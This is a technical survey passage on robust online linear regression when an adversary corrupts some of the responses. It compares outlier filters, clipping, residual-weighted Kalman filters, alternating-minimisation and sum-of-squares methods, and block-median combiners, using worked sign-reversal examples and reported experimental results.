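The other terms of order 1/n, up to logarithms, depend on the starting point and the step size. The size of the outliers does not matter. If half the responses are grossly wrong, the main term is 4 times as large as on clean data, and if 90% are wrong, it is 100 times as large. For a learner that knew which examples to discard, these factors would be 2 and 10.

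Their 2020 experiments used synthetic Gaussian data with more than half the responses corrupted. The corruption was 1,000 in a quarter of all examples, about 32 in another quarter, and between 1 and 10 in the remaining corrupted ones. Averaged over five runs, absolute loss did almost as well as least squares trained only on the uncorrupted examples. Huber loss did about as well as absolute loss when its threshold was well chosen. A threshold five times too large made it slow and led to a worse answer, while one five times too small only made it slow. Squared loss was not competitive. All the methods made five passes over the data, although the theorem covers a single pass.

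### Skipping the largest gradients

van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, drop the assumptions about Gaussian data and random corruption. They assume only that at most k rounds are outliers and that the coefficients stay within a region of diameter D. Their score, robust regret, is ordinary regret summed over the other rounds. Even an infinitely large outlier then adds nothing to the score directly, though it can still ruin the learner.

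The filter keeps a list of the k + 1 longest gradients so far. In each round, it first adds the new gradient to the list if that gradient is long enough. It then skips the round if the new gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest one on the list.

At most k entries on the list can come from outliers, so at least one is clean. The shortest entry is therefore no longer than G, the length of the longest clean gradient, and no gradient longer than 2G reaches the learner. The factor of 2 limits how many clean rounds the filter skips. Every skipped gradient goes onto the list, so after k + 1 skips the shortest entry has at least doubled. The lengths of the skipped clean gradients therefore add up to at most 2G(k + 1), however long the stream is.

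Combined with online gradient descent, the filter achieves a robust regret of at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2)

So the usual rate still holds with up to about √T outliers. The filter needs only an upper bound on k, although the regret grows with that bound. *LEARN* (2024), which proposes a non-convex loss for the same problem, instead describes the filter as requiring precise knowledge of k.

The term in k is unavoidable. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the gradient in each of the first k rounds to +G or −G, so no learner can expect to gain anything. Afterwards, the adversary picks one sign at random and declares the rounds with that sign to be outliers. The remaining rounds, about k/2 of them, all have the same gradient, and the best fixed coefficient gains GD/2 in each, so the expected regret is at least DGk/4.

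Van Erven and colleagues need a different assumption to tolerate a constant share of outliers. They assume that the gradients are independent draws from one distribution, and they define an outlier as a gradient whose length exceeds a fixed quantile of the length distribution. Under these conditions, a second filter keeps the expected robust regret at order √(T ln T). This definition covers heavy-tailed data but not an attacker who sends gradients of ordinary length.

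Sign-reversed data can pass the main filter too. Suppose k = 20 and the learner starts from a slope of 0 on the ±1 stream. The filter skips the first 20 examples while its list fills up, and the list then holds 21 gradients of length 1. Once the slope reaches 1, a reversed example has a gradient of length 2, which does not exceed the limit. All 20 reversed examples pass, and at a step size of 0.01 the slope falls to 0.64, as it would without a filter. The filter does skip the single response of 101, which has a gradient of length 100.

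### Clipping without a boundary

These bounds depend on D, the diameter of the set of allowed coefficients, but ordinary regression rarely limits the coefficients. Zhang and Cutkosky give an example in which negated gradients drive an unbounded learner exponentially far from its target. They use gradient clipping and an added penalty instead of a limit on the coefficients.

If the designer knows G, clipping every received gradient to length G never moves it further from the true one. What remains of the corruption can still add up to kG·max‖w_t‖ to the regret, because a wrong gradient does more damage when the coefficients are large. The penalty has to cancel this amount without costing much at the coefficients u that the learner competes with. In round t it is

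kG · ‖w‖^q / (α^q + Σ_{s≤t} ‖w_s‖^q)^(1−1/q), with q = ln T

for w up to the length of w_t, and it continues as a straight line beyond that. The constant α is small. Replacing every denominator by the final, largest one shows that the penalties on the learner's own coefficients add up to at least kG(max‖w_t‖ − α), which covers the damage. The total penalty at a fixed u is only of order kG‖u‖, up to logarithms.

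This yields the regret of order ‖u‖G(√T + k) mentioned earlier. The regret against u = 0 stays below a constant for any amount of corruption, so the learner never does much worse than a model that always predicts zero. There is also a matching lower bound. If no gradient is longer than 1, then for any chosen length there are coefficients u of that length, and a stream with k corrupted gradients, for which the regret is at least of order ‖u‖(√T + k).

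If G is unknown, the learner starts with a small clipping threshold and raises it only after k + 1 received gradients have exceeded it. At most k received gradients can be longer than 2G, so the attacker can't keep raising the threshold. Not knowing G adds a term of order (‖u‖² + G²)k to the regret bound, and Zhang and Cutkosky leave open whether the factor k in this term is necessary.

These theorems suit absolute and Huber losses better than squared loss. Under absolute loss, the gradient's norm is at most ‖x‖, and a corrupted response can at most flip the gradient's sign. Under squared loss, the gradient grows with the prediction error, so without a bound on that error the designer has no obvious choice of G.

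### A Kalman filter with residual weights

Recursive least squares can also use residual weights. The Kalman filter estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, and recursive least squares is the special case in which the state is the vector of coefficients and does not change. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the information in each measurement by a weight s_t. For regression with noise variance σ², this is recursive least squares with the sample weight s_t/σ².

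This method is called the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF). The main choice for s_t is the inverse multiquadratic weight, with or without first dividing the residual by σ. The alternative is hard rejection. Neither requires repeated optimisation, so an update takes about as long as in the ordinary filter.

The product s·|r| determines how far an example moves the fit. For the inverse multiquadratic weight, this product rises to c/2 at a residual of c and then falls towards zero. On the ±1 stream with σ = 1, c = 1 and 999 earlier clean examples, the response of 101 moves the slope by about 0.00001 with this weight, compared with 0.1 for recursive least squares. The most damaging response with this weight has a residual of 1 and moves the slope by 0.0005.

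Duran-Martin and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The filter represents its uncertainty about the coefficients as a Gaussian distribution, and they measure how much this distribution changes, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, when an attacker replaces the latest response. The divergence is unbounded for the ordinary Kalman filter, but bounded for the weighted filter if s and s·|y| are both bounded. The theorem covers a single corrupted response and does not cover the clean error after a long run of them.

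The 2024 tests involved tracking a simulated object moving in a plane. With heavy-tailed measurement noise, both versions of the weighted filter followed the object more closely than two existing robust filters did. Those two did about as badly as the ordinary Kalman filter. When 5% of the measurements were centred on twice the true position, one of the existing robust filters also coped, but it took 3.7 times as long to run as the ordinary filter. The hard-rejection version of the weighted filter occasionally made large errors in that test.

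They also trained small neural networks on standard regression datasets after replacing 10% of the responses with random numbers between −50 and 50. The weighted filters had a lower median error than online gradient descent and ran faster. But the median doesn't reflect large errors on a minority of examples, and random replacements are easier to recognise than ones chosen by an attacker. They chose each method's settings to minimise the score on the first trial, which a user facing an unknown attack can't do.

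Giving less weight to large errors makes the filter slower to respond when the state really changes. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (Liu, 2025) adds a rule that raises the filter's uncertainty when a residual is larger than expected, so that the filter takes larger steps. In simulated tracking with bursts of real movement and occasional outliers, the filter with this rule had lower losses than the weighted filter in the worst 5% of cases.

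But outliers also affect the new rule. With one coefficient and Liu's formulas, a very large residual r raises the uncertainty in proportion to r², while the weight falls as 1/r². These effects cancel, so the coefficient again shifts in proportion to the residual. With c = 1 and Liu's smoothing parameter at 0.9, the response of 101 would move the slope by about 9.

*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt et al., 2026) describes a learner that handles change by storing a separate set of coefficients for each regime, so that it can return to an old relation when it reappears. The paper proves that residual weights alone do not make such a learner robust, because an extreme response fits every existing regime badly and the learner creates a new one for it. The proposed method assigns whole batches to regimes, which prevents a single outlier from creating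 a new regime.

The synthetic test stream had 2,500 examples, 100 covariates and three regimes, and 1% of its responses were random numbers between −600 and 600. The root mean squared forecasting error was 46 with batches and weights, 104 with weights alone and 102 with neither. The two versions without batches each created more than 30 false regimes. Batching delayed the detection of real changes by an average of 3.4 examples. On price-related trading data, where regimes changed quickly, the tuning procedure chose a batch size of 1, which removes the protection that batching provides.

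A block of 20 reversed examples would probably fill several batches and be assigned its own regime. The learner would predict with the wrong sign during the block, but it could return to the stored clean coefficients soon afterwards. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how a bound on the influence of outliers affects predictive performance.

### Drift, bad starts and small residuals

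Hard rejection looked perfect against 20 reversed examples because the learner had already found the true slope, which did not change. The next table uses the stream whose slope switches from 1 to −1 for the last 400 examples. It gives the total squared clean error over those examples, first if the relation really changed and then if an attacker reversed the responses. The settings are the same as before, and each learner starts the 400 examples at a slope of 1.

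| Rule | Genuine change | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 201 | 1,015 |
| Absolute loss | 269 | 1,065 |
| Huber loss | 285 | 903 |
| Inverse multiquadratic | 598 | 435 |
| Hard rejection | 1,600 | 0 |

After a genuine change, every new example has a residual of 2, so the rejection rule would discard all of them forever. Absolute loss doesn't protect against a block this long. The learner with absolute loss moves more slowly at first than the one with squared loss, but after 200 reversed examples it has reached −1, while the learner with squared loss is still at −0.73.

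A learner whose slope starts at −1 rejects every clean example, because the residual is 2, and accepts the reversed examples, which it fits perfectly. On the noise-free stream, a single example can decide the outcome if the slope starts at 0. Clean and reversed examples then both have residuals of size 1, which the rule barely accepts. If the first example is reversed, the slope moves to −0.01, the residual on clean examples grows to 1.01, and the learner rejects every clean example from then on. With 40% of the examples reversed at random, it therefore has a 40% chance of settling on −1.

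A designer can reduce this risk by fitting the first model to trusted data, or by starting with a high threshold and lowering it gradually. Both remedies depend on the early part of the stream being mostly clean.

An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep the prediction errors below it. If each false response lies exactly 1 below the current prediction at x = 1, the rejection rule accepts it at full weight, and the slope falls by 0.01 each time. The slope goes from 1 to −1 in 200 examples, at least as fast as under absolute loss. The inverse multiquadratic weight halves the speed. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poisoned data made to look ordinary also got past the published defences they tested.

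### Rare covariates defeat every convex loss

Absolute and Huber losses are convex, so their pull ρ′(r) never weakens as the residual grows. Convexity also keeps a learner from getting stuck in a poor local minimum after a bad start, as can happen with a rejection rule. However, Chen and colleagues prove that convexity prevents these losses from achieving the best possible clean error, even when the attacker can change only responses, in randomly chosen rounds.

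Their construction has a single covariate, a true slope of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Almost every example has x = 1, but one in 100,000 has x = −1,000. The attacker sets 10% of the responses at x = 1 to 1,001 and doesn't corrupt the rare examples.

Under absolute loss, the gradient with respect to the slope has magnitude |x| for each example. The corrupted examples push the slope up with an average gradient of 0.1 per round. Any positive slope gives a large error at x = −1,000, so the rare examples push the slope back down, but their average gradient is only 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. The slope therefore rises until the average gradient from the clean examples at x = 1 balances the remaining 0.09. Because their noise lies on both sides of zero, this happens only when the slope reaches about 0.126.

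At x = 1, this gives a squared error of 0.016. At x = −1,000, the prediction is −126 instead of 0, and the squared error is about 15,800. Averaged over the stream, the rare examples add another 0.16, while the unavoidable error is of order p²σ², or 0.01 here. If the rare covariate were −10,000 and ten times rarer, the limit would stay the same but the rare examples would add about 1.6.

The loss and the score weight large covariates differently. A covariate of 1,000 counts a thousand times as much as a covariate of 1 in the absolute loss, but a million times as much in the squared clean error used as the score. Squared loss would weight these rare examples as heavily as the score does, but the responses of 1,001 would then pull the slope up to about 9.

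Choosing another convex loss does not help. The corrupted examples have enormous residuals, so their gradients are about as large as the loss allows, and the rare examples together can offset only about a tenth of their effect. The clean common examples must balance the rest, which requires a shift in the slope of at least order p. If the loss is asymmetric enough to cancel this shift, the attacker makes the false responses negative instead. For noise with standard deviation σ and true responses of size up to R, the squared clean error is therefore at least of order p³Rσ, which exceeds p²σ² once R is much larger than σ/p.

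The failure depends on rare covariates. Chen and colleagues note that Huber regression achieves error of order p²σ² when the covariates are hypercontractive, which means that no small group of examples holds most of the information about any direction. This fits the good results for absolute loss on Gaussian data.

A non-convex rule such as hard rejection would discard the responses of 1,001 and would not be subject to the lower bound, but it would be vulnerable to the bad starts described above. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm is also non-convex, but it chooses the weights of many examples together and requires the examples it keeps to cover every direction almost as well as the full data do.

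## Choosing the weights of many examples together

A learner that weights each example once, on arrival, can compare it only with the current model, so hard rejection can settle on a slope with the wrong sign. Storing a buffer of examples lets the learner try several models on the same data and revise the weights later. On the ±1 stream with 400 of 1,000 examples reversed, a slope of 1 fits 600 examples perfectly and a slope of −1 fits the other 400. If the designer assumes that fewer than half the examples are corrupted, the correct slope is 1, regardless of the learner's starting slope.

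With many covariates, the candidate models are no longer obvious. There are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 600 examples out of 1,000, so a practical method has to find a good set without trying every set. It also needs a rule about which examples it may discard.

### Which examples the learner may discard

The natural rule is to choose the coefficients and the 90% of examples that together give the smallest squared residuals. This can fail badly when some covariates are rare. Suppose a buffer holds a million noise-free examples, of which 990,000 have x = (1, 0) and 10,000 have x = (0, 1), and the second coefficient is 1. An attacker controls a random 10% of the responses, including about 1,000 of the rare ones. The attacker changes those 1,000 responses from 1 to −1 and leaves the rest alone.

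The learner may discard up to 100,000 examples, so it can reach zero squared error in two ways. It can discard the 1,000 reversed examples and find the true coefficient, or it can discard the 9,000 clean rare examples, keep the reversed ones, and set the second coefficient to −1.

Chen and colleagues rule out the false fit with a constraint on the weights. Let s_t be the weight of example t, between 0 and 1, and let p be an upper bound on the corrupted share. For every direction v, the weights must satisfy

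(1/n) Σ (1 − s_t)(v·x_t)² ≤ p · (1/n) Σ (v·x_t)² + α‖v‖²

The left side measures how much of the data's coverage of v the learner discards. Apart from the small allowance α, the learner may discard at most a share p of the coverage in any direction. In the example, it can discard about 1,000 of the 10,000 rare examples, so it cannot discard 9,000.

The truly clean examples satisfy this constraint because a coin toss, independent of the covariates, decides which rounds are corrupted. The corrupted examples therefore account for a share p of the coverage in every direction on average. If α is of order √(p ln(d/δ)/n), the deviation from this average stays below α in all directions at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds even if an adversary picks the covariates one by one, provided that each round's coin is tossed after its covariates are picked. An adversary who chose which rounds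 to corrupt could corrupt all the rare examples, and the clean set would then violate the constraint.

The allowance makes small buffers much less useful. With a constant of 1 and δ = 5%, it amounts to about 600 extra rare examples in the buffer of a million. In a buffer of 1,000 with ten rare examples, it amounts to 19, so the constraint would let the learner discard all ten.

### Alternating between the fit and the weights

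The full problem is to minimise

(1/n) Σ s_t (y_t − w·x_t)²

over both the coefficients w and the weights, subject to the constraint above, a total weight of at least (1 − p − α)n, and a limit R on the length of w. Finding the best w and the best weights at the same time is hard, but each is manageable when the other is fixed. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SCRAM (spectrally regularised alternating minimisation), starts from w = 0 and repeats two steps:

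1. With w fixed, find the best weights. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with a constraint on a matrix, which standard software can solve.
2. With the weights fixed, find the best w by weighted least squares.

Neither step can increase the loss, and the algorithm stops once the improvement becomes negligible. (The printed pseudocode instead stops when the loss rises, which never happens. The proof uses the correct test.)

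Alternation can stop short of the best solution, so the proof has to cover every point where it might stop. To illustrate with the noise-free case, ignoring α, let E be the mean squared clean error of w over the buffer. The clean examples account for at least (1 − p)E, and the weights can discard at most pE. The remaining clean examples therefore pull w towards the truth with a strength of at least (1 − 2p)E.

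The corrupted examples can pull the other way. But the weights are the best available for this w, so the weighted loss on corrupted examples can't exceed the loss that the learner avoids by discarding clean ones, which is at most pE. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the pull of the corrupted examples is then also at most pE. When the algorithm stops, the two pulls balance, so (1 − 2p)E ≤ pE. If p is below one third, E must be 0.

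With noise of size at most σ and a large buffer, the root mean squared clean error is of order pσ/(1/3 − p)². When p is bounded away from 1/3, this matches the unavoidable error up to a constant factor. Unlike the error of convex losses, the clean error doesn't grow with the size of the true responses.

### The false solution at one third

On the ±1 stream, the learner can settle on a wrong slope once p reaches one third. Suppose 40% of the examples are reversed and the current slope is −1. The clean examples have the larger residuals, so the learner discards as many of them as it is allowed to, which is 40% of the data. That leaves 20% clean and 40% reversed, and weighted least squares gives a slope of −1/3. The clean residuals are still larger, at 4/3 against 2/3, so the next round discards clean examples again and the slope stays at −1/3.

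If 30% of the examples are reversed, the same start leaves the learner with 70% of the examples: 40% that are clean and the 30% that are reversed. The slope becomes 0.14. The reversed examples then have the larger residuals, so the learner discards them and reaches a slope of 1. If exactly one third are reversed, the slope becomes 0 and can stay there.

Weighted least squares, fitted to all the attacker's examples and a random half of the clean ones, would give the midpoint between the attacker's model and the true one. Chen and colleagues describe this false solution as the attacker's model itself, but the algorithm can get stuck at the midpoint too, so their conclusion about one third still holds.

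The false solution at 40% has a loss of 0.53, while the true one has a loss of 0, so a learner that could find the lowest loss would choose correctly. The method for larger p is based on this idea and uses a *sum-of-squares relaxation*. It searches for a table of averages that a probability distribution over solutions might have, rather than for one set of weights and coefficients. The table covers all products of up to four unknowns. It must pass certain consistency checks, which make the search convex but don't guarantee that any actual distribution matches the table.

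The true solution is one of the candidates, so the minimum loss over all tables can't exceed the true solution's loss, which is 0 without noise. Every clean example that the learner keeps must therefore fit perfectly, and any error on clean examples must come from those it discards, which account for at most pE. But the clean examples together account for at least (1 − p)E, so (1 − p)E ≤ pE, and E must be 0 for any p below one half. One half is the breakdown point, so no method can tolerate a larger p.

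The method runs in polynomial time, but for 1,000 examples with one covariate, a direct implementation needs a matrix with about half a million rows and as many columns, which takes roughly two terabytes of memory. When corruption is below about 30%, the alternating algorithm gives the same kind of guarantee with far fewer computing resources.

### Turning the batch method into a predictor

A robust fit to a buffer is accurate only on covariates like those in the buffer. If every stored example has x = (1, 0), the fit contains no information about the second coefficient, and an adversary can send x = (0, 1) next. The online method therefore keeps a region that should contain the true coefficients and predicts with a point w near its centre, instead of with the latest robust fit.

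After each new example, the learner makes a robust fit v to the buffer and calculates the average of ((w − v)·x)² over the stored covariates. If the average is small, w has been predicting well and the learner keeps it. A large average means that w is wrong, because v is known to be close to the truth on these covariates. The gradient of the average at w then defines a hyperplane that separates w from the true coefficients. The learner discards the side containing w, moves to a new centre and empties the buffer.

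With one covariate, this is bisection. If the slope lies between −2 and 2, the learner starts at the midpoint, 0. If a robust fit then estimates the slope as 1, the learner rules out negative slopes and moves to 1, the midpoint of the remaining interval from 0 to 2.

In d dimensions the learner needs at most of order d ln(Rd/r) cuts to get within a distance r of the truth. Before each check it must collect at least N examples, and the squared error could be as large as 4R² on each of them. Chen and colleagues choose N = (T/d)^(2/3) and r = 1/T. With high probability, for any fixed p below one half, the total squared clean error is then at most of order

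p² ln(1/p) σ² T + (terms that grow more slowly than T)

As the corruption rate p approaches the breakdown point, the hidden constant in the first term grows in proportion to 1/ρ⁴, where ρ² = 1/(2p) − 1. This factor is 16 at 40% corruption and 81 at 45%.

The other terms matter for any realistic stream. The slowest to shrink is of order (d/T)^(1/6) per round, so a stream must be a million times longer to reduce it tenfold. With a million rounds, 100 covariates, and R and the constants set to 1, the method may need about 1,800 cuts, each after 464 examples, which together use 85% of the stream. A variant for very many covariates, or for kernel regression, replaces the cuts with gradient steps. Its bound doesn't depend on d, but it approaches the limit even more slowly, with a remainder of order T^(−1/10) per round.

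Memory is also a problem. The published algorithm empties the buffer only after a cut, so once it has found good coefficients, it stores every later example and refits all of them each round. The proof would still work if the learner checked w once every N examples and then emptied the buffer whether or not it had made a cut. Each block would either pass the check, which limits its total error, or produce a cut. The learner would store only N examples, which is 10,000 for one covariate and a million rounds.

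A short buffer would be more vulnerable to a solid block of reversed examples, which the theorem doesn't cover. If such a block filled the buffer, the robust fit would have the wrong sign, and the learner would permanently exclude the true coefficients. Drift in the true coefficients is just as dangerous, because the new coefficients may lie in a region the learner has already removed. Chen and colleagues prove their bounds but don't test the algorithms on data.

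### Fitting each block and combining the results

Much cheaper methods fit a model to each block, discard the block and combine the fits. Averaging them isn't safe, because one block with mostly corrupted examples can produce an arbitrarily bad fit. Feng, Xu and Mannor (2017), in *Outlier Robust Online Learning*, use a running estimate ŵ that moves a limited distance towards each new block's fit b_t:

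ŵ_t = ŵ_{t−1} + (2/(ct)) · (b_t − ŵ_{t−1}) / ‖b_t − ŵ_{t−1}‖

Here c is a constant. This is the absolute-loss rule applied to blocks instead of examples, so a block's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the current estimate. One corrupted block can move the estimate by at most 2/(ct), however badly it fits.

The estimate converges to the *geometric median* of the block fits, the point with the smallest total distance to them. If a fraction γ of the fits lie farther than r from the truth, the geometric median lies within r(1 − γ)/√(1 − 2γ) of the truth. This bound is 1.34r when γ is 40% and 3.6r when it is 49%.

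Each block's fit must also be robust. For each coefficient, Feng and colleagues multiply the covariate by the response in every example, drop the largest products and combine the rest. This method assumes uncorrelated covariates of equal variance, and it can single out corrupted examples only by the size of their products. In their 2017 simulations, the corrupted examples had reversed coefficients, but they also had covariates ranging from −10 to 10, while the clean covariates had a standard deviation of 1. Reversing only the signs of the responses wouldn't change the size of any product, so trimming would remove clean and reversed examples alike.

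*Online and Distributed Robust Regressions under Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the clean subset of each block from its residuals, without knowing the corrupted share. The learner fits least squares, keeps the examples with the smallest residuals, and repeats. To decide how many to keep, it uses a reference residual at some rank τ₀ in the upper half of the sorted residuals. The largest residual it keeps, at rank τ, may be at most 2τ/τ₀ times the reference.

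This rule works well against large errors but can miss sign reversal. On the ±1 stream with 10% reversed, the first fit leaves residuals of 0.2 on the clean examples and 1.8 on the reversed ones. The rule allows at most 0.8, so the learner discards the reversed examples and finds the true slope. With 40% reversed, the residuals are 0.8 and 1.2, and the rule allows more than 2.6, so the learner discards nothing and the slope stays at 0.2.

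To combine the blocks, the learner finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of the fits and contains more than half of them. It then takes the geometric median of the fits in that ball. If more than half of all the fits are good, meaning within ε of the truth, the ball's radius is at most 2ε, because any two good fits are within 2ε of each other. The ball must contain at least one good fit, so its centre is within 3ε of the truth and the final estimate is within 5ε.

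The online version stores only the last few fits, seven by default. Each new fit replaces the oldest one outside the current majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error after one such update is at most 5ε + 4ε/m, where m is the size of the majority. With seven fits, m = 4 and the bound is 6ε.

The 2017 tests of the methods used 20 synthetic blocks in random order. Corrupted responses, drawn at random from a wide range, made up 90% of the responses in bad blocks and 10% in the others. The true coefficient vector had a length of 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in this table.

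| Method | No bad blocks | 1 bad | 4 bad | 8 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive-aggressive | 1.537 | 1.577 | 1.573 | 1.483 |
| Average of least-squares fits | 0.126 | 0.133 | 0.169 | 0.208 |
| Average of robust fits | 0.011 | 0.065 | 0.131 | 0.185 |
| Running geometric median, true corrupted share known | 0.078 | 0.089 | 0.106 | 0.150 |
| Running geometric median, share set to one half | 0.346 | 0.362 | 0.392 | 0.442 |
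| Majority of fits, online | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Majority of fits, all blocks stored | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

One bad block made the average of robust fits six times worse but hardly affected the majority method. With eight bad blocks, 42% of all responses were corrupted, but the corruption was random, which made the task easier because bad blocks were unlikely to produce the same wrong coefficients.

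The online majority method had a mean absolute error of 3.56 on New York rental prices from Airbnb when 40% of the training prices were changed by up to half. Averaging least-squares fits gave an error of 4.36, and averaging robust fits gave 42.7. Feng and colleagues' method predicted image tags correctly 36% of the time, compared with 27% for averaging and 23% for stochastic gradient descent.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also requires every large subset of a block to cover all directions well. This requirement excludes rare covariates, which their residual rule could discard entirely.

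The replacement rule never removes a fit that belongs to the current majority, so the learner can fail to follow drift. If four of the seven stored fits have a slope of 1 and the stream switches to −1, the new fits can only replace the other three. The estimate then stays at 1 forever, whether the change is an attack or genuine. Likewise, if the first seven blocks are reversed, the slope stays at −1 however many clean blocks follow.

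### Comparing two consecutive updates

Hu and Duan defend against infrequent attacks with task-to-task verification, which compares each batch with the previous one to decide whether to accept it. A large update is ambiguous on its own, so their score combines the last two updates to cancel out the older model.

The case of one coefficient shows how. Let b_t be the least-squares fit to batch t alone, and let the learner update by w_t = c_t w_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)b_t. Then

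(w_t − w_{t−1})/(1 − c_t) − c_{t−1}(w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})/(1 − c_{t−1}) = b_t − b_{t−1}

The score is the size of this difference, so it measures only how much the two batches disagree. With more coefficients, the method compares the batches in the directions that both cover.

If the score is too high, it doesn't identify which batch is corrupted, so the learner discards both and restores the model it had before processing them. In effect, both batches get a weight of 0, while accepted batches keep equal weight, as in recursive least squares without forgetting. For d coefficients, the method stores 3d² + 2d numbers, or 30,200 for d = 100.

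The convergence theorem assumes that the true coefficients are fixed and that a constant share of the batches provides information about each direction. If the attacker corrupts K of the T batches, the expected squared error of the coefficients is at most of order K²/(εT), where ε is the accepted probability of a false alarm. The error approaches zero if K stays fixed as the stream grows, but if K is a fixed share of T, the bound grows with T and is useless.

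The theorem's alarm threshold is very high because it allows for noise of any distribution. For 1,000 batches of ten examples on the ±1 stream, with noise of standard deviation 1 and ε = 5%, the threshold is 63, but a reversed batch differs from a clean one by only 2. If the noise is known to be Gaussian, a threshold of about 2.1 is enough, and it falls to 1.5 with batches of 20. In practice, Hu and Duan raise an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen multiple of its recent average.

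In their 2026 image tests with ten poisoned batches out of 100, the method detected every attack. When only the final linear layer of a pretrained network kept learning, the method's accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. An undefended learner that stored some old examples did better than one that stored none, because clean stored examples limited how far the model could move. That advantage disappeared when the attacker frequently added carefully chosen noise to the data.

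The method can fail when an attack spans several consecutive batches. After an alarm, the printed algorithm has no earlier batch to compare the next one with, so it accepts that batch unchecked. If 20 reversed batches arrive in a row, the first raises an alarm and the learner accepts the second. It also accepts the next 18, because each agrees with the one before it. The first clean batch afterwards raises another alarm, but this removes only the last reversed batch, and 18 remain in the model. Three reversed batches in a row are enough to leave one in the model, and if the attacker can make the changes as large as they like, that one can do unlimited damage. The theorem does not exclude consecutive attacks, so the algorithm appears to need an extra check after each alarm. When ten attacks were placed at random among 100 batches, the chance of three in a row was at most about 7%.

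The same gap lets the learner follow a genuine change, because the learner accepts any new relation that lasts more than a couple of batches.

The next table shows the final slope from each of these methods on the ±1 stream, with 400 of 1,000 examples reversed and the stream divided into 20 blocks of 50. The results assume that there is almost no noise and that an alarm goes off only when one block's slope is 1 and the next block's is −1. The last two methods store the whole stream.

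| Method | Reversed examples evenly spaced | First 8 blocks reversed | Last 8 blocks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive least squares | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Geometric median of all least-squares block fits | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of seven stored fits, online | 0.2 | −1 | 1 |
| Task-to-task verification | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Alternating weights and fit | 1 or −0.33 | 1 or −0.33 | 1 or −0.33 |
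| Sum-of-squares relaxation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reversed examples are evenly spaced, every block gives the same wrong slope, so comparing blocks can't reveal the problem. The alternating method starts from a slope of 0, where all residuals are equal, so its result depends on which examples the software discards first. Only the sum-of-squares method finds the true slope in all three cases, although with a single covariate, the median of the products xy would also find it, with very little computation.
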